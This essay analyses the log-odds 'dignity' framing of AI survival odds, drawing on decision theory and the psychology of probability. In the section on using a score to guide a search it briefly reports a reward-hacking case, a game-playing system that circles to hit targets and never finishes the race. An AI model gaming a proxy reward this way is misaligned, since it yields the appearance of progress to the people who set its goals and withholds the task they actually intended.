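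Russell's numerical example exaggerates the correction. He supposes the true probabilities centre on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He says Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. That would be right if the true probabilities centred on 10⁻²⁰. With the centre at 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal should multiply the estimate by about 2.6, because there is some chance the true probability is much higher. He should reduce only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹², and he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by nine.

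Either way, as Russell acknowledges, the correction is always finite, so a mugger could overcome it by promising more. The correction also means Pascal should raise very low estimates, because they are likely to be too low. Strangely, he may then end up refusing the muggers who look most honest and paying those who look least honest.

### Small steps on a large risk

A participant in the 2022 discussion was surprised to see a defender of Yudkowsky's post multiply small probabilities by vast stakes, because Yudkowsky had long rejected such reasoning. The reply quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky says that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else should have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and people should work on that instead.

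The essay treats a small contribution to a large effort differently. If a project has a serious chance of saving the world, each extra dollar can account for only a tiny part of that chance. Yudkowsky says giving that dollar is not a Pascal's wager, an argument that uses an enormous payoff to justify acting on a minute probability. It would be one only if the whole route to a good outcome were very unlikely to work and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion.

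By this test, a 1% chance of survival is no reason to give up, and the defender used it as an example of a dire estimate that was still much too high to justify doing so. But the defender agreed that hard work would not be worthwhile if it raised the odds from 1 in 10^(10^100) to five times that. This is an improvement of 2.3 bits, the same as any other fivefold increase in small odds, so the defender can't have valued every bit equally.

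Spending a fixed amount of effort per bit of log-odds would reverse Yudkowsky's distinction. Raising a probability from one in a trillion to two in a trillion gains a whole bit, while adding one in a trillion to a 50% chance gains only about six trillionths of a bit. The two gains are equal in expected utility, but someone following this rule would make large sacrifices when the whole route was almost impossible and next to none for a small addition to a 50% chance.

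Anyone persuaded by Tarsney's voting example may find the reply incomplete. If it seems wrong to give up a sure good to raise a chance by one in a trillion, it may seem just as wrong when that chance starts at 50%. The reply addresses the objection to relying on an almost hopeless plan, but not the objection to giving up so much for such a small difference. Yudkowsky's advice to look for something with a better chance also depends on a better option existing, which someone who thinks every plan is almost hopeless may doubt.

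### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, takes a different approach to long shots. People who follow it can care about how an option's good and bad outcomes are spread, as well as about the average. They start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the formula is

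REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the middle and best outcomes. The risk function, r, rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x^k with k greater than 1, the person is averse to risk, and a larger k means more aversion.

Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the theory in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* with a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. At one reserve, she is sure to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, but choosing the first seems reasonable. With k equal to 1.5, r(½) is about 0.35, so she values the gamble only as much as seeing about 35 new species for certain.

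When survival and catastrophe are the only possible outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 0, risk-weighted expected utility is r(p). It always rises with p, so it ranks survival plans in the same order as expected utility and overall log-odds do. But because r is nearly flat near zero, a bit is worth less than under ordinary expected utility when survival is very unlikely, whereas a fixed value per bit makes it worth more. In the earlier example, with bits costing 100 units and k equal to 1.5, the chance of survival has to be above about 0.14%, instead of 0.01%, before one more bit is worth buying. At a 50% chance, a bit is worth about 191,000 units, compared with 167,000 under ordinary expected utility.

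Unlike expected log-odds, risk-weighted expected utility depends only on the final probabilities, so two urns count the same as one.

### Pettigrew's model

Because survival can turn out well or badly, risk aversion can do more than change how much a bit of log-odds is worth. Pettigrew values four possible futures in years of extremely happy human life. The last two columns of the table give each future's weight in ordinary expected utility and its weight when k is 1.5.

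| Future | Value | Ordinary weight (probability) | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, so it dominates the ordinary calculation. Risk aversion divides the happy future's weight by more than 300 and multiplies the miserable future's by 1.5. The miserable future then counts for almost five times as much as the happy one, and the total value becomes negative, which is worse than extinction, valued at very slightly above zero.

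Pettigrew compares doing nothing with donating to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund comes first, with a gain of about a billion years of extremely happy life. With k at 1.5, the order reverses and the Quiet End Foundation comes first. Pettigrew says that many readers will take this result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. He is undecided himself and does not urge anyone to donate to such a foundation.

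Log-odds of survival could never produce this result, because the miserable future counts as a success under that measure, which also means the measure can't be used to detect the danger. Someone using maxipok would count that future as a failure, since it permanently destroys humanity's potential, but as no worse than extinction.

The result is quite robust in some respects. It holds for any probability of extinction if k is at least 1.5. Art, science and other achievements might make the happy future more valuable than its pleasures alone would, but the result still holds if they multiply its value by 2.5 when k is 1.5, or by eight when k is 1.6.

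The result is much more fragile if the miserable future is less likely. One reader doubted that the probability of such a future was as high as 1 in 10 million, since people whose lives were that bad might end them, and rulers with enough power to prevent this could just as easily make them happy. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives are not worth living, but agreed that the result was reasonably sensitive to this number. With k at 1.5, the result reverses if the probability falls below about 1 in 24 million. If the probability were 1 in 10 billion, even someone with k at 50 would prefer survival. No one can estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell whether the result holds.

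The same reader thought that most people would consider it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk of misery when a wonderful future was far more likely. If so, the theory may poorly describe the ordinary caution that made it attractive. Pettigrew answered that expected utility also has strange implications at this scale, such as that we should pass up the chance to save a million lives in order to add 1 in 10¹⁴ to the probability of a billion years of human existence.

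He also argues that the result could apply to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. In his example, the leader of a roped group of eight climbers must decide, without asking the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would want to go on and three to turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because decisions that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too.

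Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's caution leads to this conclusion. He describes a lottery with 100 tickets in which two cautious people both prefer one option, although the other gives the pair more in total whichever ticket is drawn. Respecting their attitudes means choosing the option they both prefer, but applying the same caution to the total, as Pettigrew does, means choosing the other. Adding up each person's risk-weighted utility would avoid this conflict, but it doesn't work for people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in futures where they don't exist.

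Mogensen also questions whether human extinction is the safe option. Other animals would remain, and a misaligned AI that caused the extinction might shape a large part of the universe according to its own values.

Even if nothing on Earth could suffer after humanity's end, there would still be uncertainty about the rest of the universe, and this can change a cautious person's choice. With k equal to 2, two certain units are better than an even chance of one or four, which scores 1.75. But if both options also include an unknown background of 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, the gamble is better, scoring 5.57 against 5.4. Both options now involve a large risk that the person can't avoid, so the smaller risk in the gamble matters less.

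Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's model by supposing a 60% chance that there is no life elsewhere, a 20% chance that the universe contains 10²⁵ units of happiness, and a 20% chance that it contains an equal amount of suffering. Survival is then better than extinction for every whole-number value of k up to 21, whereas extinction is better once k exceeds about 1.38 if the background is left out. Mogensen calls these assumptions about alien life very crude. The reply depends on them, because a cautious person who was sure that life existed only on Earth would have no such background to consider.

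## Whether log-odds help people judge and keep working

A way of scoring plans can be useful even if no one should try to maximise the score. Yudkowsky offered log-odds in 2022 partly to help people who might otherwise stop working, and some of his defenders think the scale also helps people choose between plans. Whether it helps in either way depends on human psychology.

### Staying motivated

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit of log-odds, but rounded to the nearest percentage point, the chance only goes "from 0% to 0%", as Yudkowsky put it. He told readers to focus their emotions on a goal they could reach, and added that anyone who earns humanity one point of dignity earns a hundred for themselves.

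A short restatement from 2022, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, sets out the reasoning more fully. It starts with someone who cares a great deal about survival but thinks that nothing they do has a decent chance of achieving it. People in this position often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They stay in bed, depressed, or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. They could avoid this in three ways:

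- They could change their psychology, so that poor odds no longer discourage them. This would be ideal, but few people seem able to do it.
- They could change their beliefs and persuade themselves that something they can do makes survival likely.
- They could change their goal from survival to raising the log-odds of survival. The old goal has only two possible results, whereas the new one allows for any amount of progress.

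According to the restatement, changing either beliefs or goals can lead people to choose the wrong actions, but a false belief is more dangerous than a changed goal because it leads people to infer other false beliefs.

Measuring progress in log-odds of survival does not change which of two plans is better if they take the same effort. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a researcher can raise it to 0.15% with one plan or 0.12% with another. The first plan adds about 0.6 bits and the second about 0.3, so the first is still better. But a researcher who has convinced themselves that the second plan will probably work will choose the second.

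Changing the goal is riskier when people are deciding how much to give up. In the earlier example, where gaining one bit required giving up 100 units, caring about bits for their own sake would help someone who was too discouraged to work at a 0.1% chance of survival. But it would also keep them working at 0.001%, when they should stop.

The restatement also compares the new goal to "trying to try". Yudkowsky had used that phrase in 2008 to criticize aiming only to try, because people who do so are satisfied too soon. One critic of the 2022 post had the same worry about dignity, doubting that they would fight nearly as hard for it as for survival.

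### Telling two poor plans apart

Another defence, suggested by a commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, is that people can judge which of two plans is more dignified even when they can't judge which is less likely to end in death. Both plans may seem to leave a 0% chance of survival, but one may earn four units of dignity and the other three. The commenter called this ability the crux, and agreed that the framing makes little sense to anyone who doubts that people have it.

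The commenter gave the example of a programmer who doesn't know where the bugs are and so tidies the code. Tidying makes it easier to fix whatever turns up, and the programmer can see that it is worthwhile without estimating the chance of any particular bug. Planners may likewise recognise that clearer thinking or a better-trained team would help, even if they don't know how much.

But that only requires a ranking. To say that one plan is worth four units and another three, people need to know by how much each multiplies the odds, and they can't judge that from a sense of dignity. Log-odds and dignity are therefore separate aids, although Yudkowsky defines dignity in terms of log-odds.

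Judging plans by dignity can also favour the wrong one. The commenter specified that dignity should mean doing sane things and caring whether people survive, rather than looking normal or avoiding a fuss. Someone who takes the word in its ordinary sense might reject an embarrassing plan that would help. Yudkowsky also gives some credit for effort in his own examples. He considers it more dignified if people make a heroic attempt to adapt a technique for detecting a dangerous AI, and fail because the latest system stores its data in a slightly different format. The attempt earned a fraction of a bit if it had some chance of working beforehand, but nothing if people could have known that it would fail, however heroic it was.

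Readers of *Don't die with dignity* disagreed about whether log-odds make very small probabilities easier to think about. One asked why anyone would use log-odds when everyone understands probability, and suspected people of putting a simple idea in needlessly difficult terms. Another answered that 32 units are easier to think about than a decimal with a long string of zeros. (Each unit is a factor of ten, so 32 units are about 106 bits.) A third thought it might be easier to care about removing a zero from the probability than about changing it by a tiny amount.

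The units can also confuse people. A reader of Yudkowsky's post argued for breaking ethical rules if this offered "+1e-5 odds of success", and the person replying had to guess whether that meant log-odds or probability. If survival is 0.1% likely, adding 0.00001 to the probability raises the log-odds by about 0.014 bits, roughly 1,400 times as much as adding 0.00001 bits. A finer scale also doesn't correct another problem described in the reply, which said that most people misjudge gains of this size and are often wrong even about whether the plan helps or harms.

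### Using a score to guide a search

The earlier comparison with WalkSAT gives a more precise idea of how a score can help people who don't ultimately care about it. WalkSAT starts by setting a problem's yes-or-no variables at random. At each step it picks a constraint that fails and changes one of its variables, usually the one whose change would break the fewest other constraints, but sometimes a random one. It stops when no constraint fails or it runs out of steps.

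The number of failures gives the algorithm some guidance about which change to make, whereas a score of "solved" or "not solved" would give it none. But the count can also be misleading. For example, three switches might have to satisfy the rules that every pair must match and at least one switch must be on. If all three are off, only one rule fails. Turning on any one switch satisfies that rule but breaks two others, so someone who accepted only improvements would stop with all three off and never reach the solution, which is to turn on all three. WalkSAT can escape because it has to change a variable in the failing rule even if more rules then fail.

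People who want a little more dignity from every step could get stuck in the same way. A research group might have to abandon a method that gives small, steady gains and spend two years building a better one. Overall log-odds would favor the switch if the group counted the later benefits, but people who use a score for encouragement tend to look at the next gain.

WalkSAT can also count its failures exactly and detect when it has finished. No one can do either for survival, so people have to rely on signs of progress that may stop tracking survival. The comment that proposed the comparison mentioned a similar practice in reinforcement learning, where programmers reward a game-playing system for clearing levels or collecting items as well as for winning. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how rewarding signs of progress can go wrong. A system playing a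 boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

Using log-odds for encouragement can also bring back the aversion to useful information. Someone who feels rewarded when their estimate of the log-odds rises, and punished when it falls, would feel best on average by maximising expected log-odds. They could avoid this by taking credit only for the difference their own work makes, as Yudkowsky's phrase "counterfactual dignity" suggests.

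### How readers reacted

Ladish found the idea of dying with dignity "demotivating and depressing", because dignity mattered little to him compared with dying. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their own lives, and he pictured a patient who was peaceful but no longer fighting. He thought people could be motivated by hope and still be honest about the odds. He was very confident that the framing was bad for him, but not very confident that his own slogan would suit people in general.

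Ladish also reported a conversation with a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of how "all your plans will fail". He took this as a sign of a real problem but wasn't sure how large it was. The researcher objected to the relentless criticism, not to the word "dignity" or to log-odds, and such criticism could discourage people whether they measured their chances in probabilities or log-odds.

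Other readers had different reactions. One said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Another said that the post, together with a report on a research strategy they thought unworkable, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, and they planned to spend four days finding out whether they could make progress. At least two more said the post had moved them to act. But the reader who decided to try alignment was moved by learning that the experts had no solution, which they could have learned from a post without log-odds.

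One defender of the dignity framing valued it as preparation, arguing that if survival depends on an unexpected opportunity late on, it helps if the people who matter have already come to terms with the danger and aren't panicking for the first time. Another commenter went through a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017 and thought it was important, but did not want to be in that mood during daily work. The two accounts are compatible, since a person could accept the odds once and then stop thinking about them.

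These reports are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and anyone who became discouraged and left the field would be easy to miss. No one measured how much work readers did afterwards. The post also combined log-odds with talk of death and an estimate near zero, so readers' reactions to the whole post are weak evidence about the effect of log-odds. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" or plain log-odds of survival, which would have separated some of these elements, but no one tested this on readers systematically.

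The restatement's author expected people to adopt the mindset if it helped them and drop it if it didn't. That is reasonable for a private habit but less reassuring for a prominent researcher's public announcement, which affects readers before they can decide whether they want it.

### How people weigh probabilities

Psychologists have found log-odds useful for describing how people treat probabilities. When people choose between gambles, they usually act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The probability that would explain their choices is the decision weight, π. In a model that *Probabilistic Inference* takes from Zhang and Maloney, its log-odds are a linear function of the true log-odds:

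log-odds(π) = γ × log-odds(p) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀).

Here p₀ is the probability to which people give the correct weight, and γ is the slope. If γ is 1, they weigh every probability correctly. If γ is below 1, they overweight probabilities below p₀ and underweight those above it.

Gonzalez and Wu (1999), in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, asked ten people what guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as each of 165 gambles. The gambles combined 15 pairs of prizes with 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%. For the median answers, γ was 0.44 and p₀ was about 39%. The table uses these figures to compare the true effect of one more bit with its effect on the decision weight.

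| Starting probability | True gain from one more bit | Starting decision weight | Gain in decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (outside the tested range) | 0.1 points | 3.6% | 1.2 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 9.3% | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 8.2 points | 22.7% | 5.8 points |
| 50% | 16.7 points | 43.5% | 7.6 points |

A bit gained at 50% adds 167 times as much to the true probability as a bit gained at 0.1%, but only about six times as much to the decision weight. People who weight probabilities this way would value the two bits more equally than expected utility does, though they would still value the bit at 50% more.

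Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar distortions outside gambling, in perceptual, motor and other cognitive tasks. A later summary, *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019), adds that experimenters can change both the slope and the intercept of the line. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched a series of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the reverse.

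*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why log-odds appear in people's judgments. Suppose people looking at black and white dots register the number of each colour on a roughly logarithmic scale, as they seem to do with other quantities. The logarithm for black minus the logarithm for white is the log-odds of picking a black dot at random. This would explain why people often tell proportions apart better near 0% and 100% than in the middle, and why going from 99% to 100% feels like a bigger change than going from 50% to 51%.

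The scale probably doesn't extend to the tiny probabilities that concern pessimists. The model in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* limits the range of log-odds that people can represent. If the lower limit were −6 bits, or about 1.5%, then 0.1% and 0.2% would seem identical. Tong and colleagues reanalysed data from 86 people who had estimated the proportion of dots of one colour, and found that their own model fitted better than the bounded one. But they too expect the scale to flatten near zero. Their formula replaces p/(1 − p) with

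(p + β) / (1 − p + β)

where β is a small positive number. If β were 0.01, going from 0.1% to 0.2% would register as only 0.13 bits, whereas a full bit gained at 10% would register as 0.94. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, likewise list it as an established fact that people ignore very small probabilities.

This fits Yudkowsky's remark about going from 0% to 0%. Writing the gain as one bit might help people notice a difference they would otherwise miss, or it might equally leave them unmoved once they remember how small the probability is. A habit of overweighting a 1% chance is no reason to choose plans that way, since it would also lead people to overpay for lottery tickets.

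### A small share of a large problem

Experiments on charity bear more directly on motivation. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Someone who cared only about the number of lives saved would give the same answer both times. The same researchers found people less willing to support aid that would save 4,500 refugees when the camp was larger.

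In *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who had received $5 for completing a survey gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.43 if they also read statistics about millions of hungry people. The experiment doesn't show whether the statistics reduced giving by making her share of the problem look small or by making donors think more coldly.

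Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% removes about a thousandth of the danger, so these results suggest that people will undervalue the gain. Calling it a doubling compares it with the existing chance of survival instead of the remaining danger. Medical researchers have tested a similar change of wording, in which a treatment that cuts a risk from 2% to 1% is said to lower it by half instead of by one percentage point. Akl and colleagues (2011), in *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions*, reviewed 35 studies of how risks are worded. People found the relative version ("by half") more persuasive, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but understood it no better.

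None of these experiments tested log-odds as a way of motivating people or helping them choose between long shots. The medical result comes closest, and it supports the claim about motivation more than the one about judgement. It also comes from short questionnaires, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to help people keep working for years. To test that, someone would have to give researchers the same estimates in different units, without any talk of dying, and see who was still working a year later.
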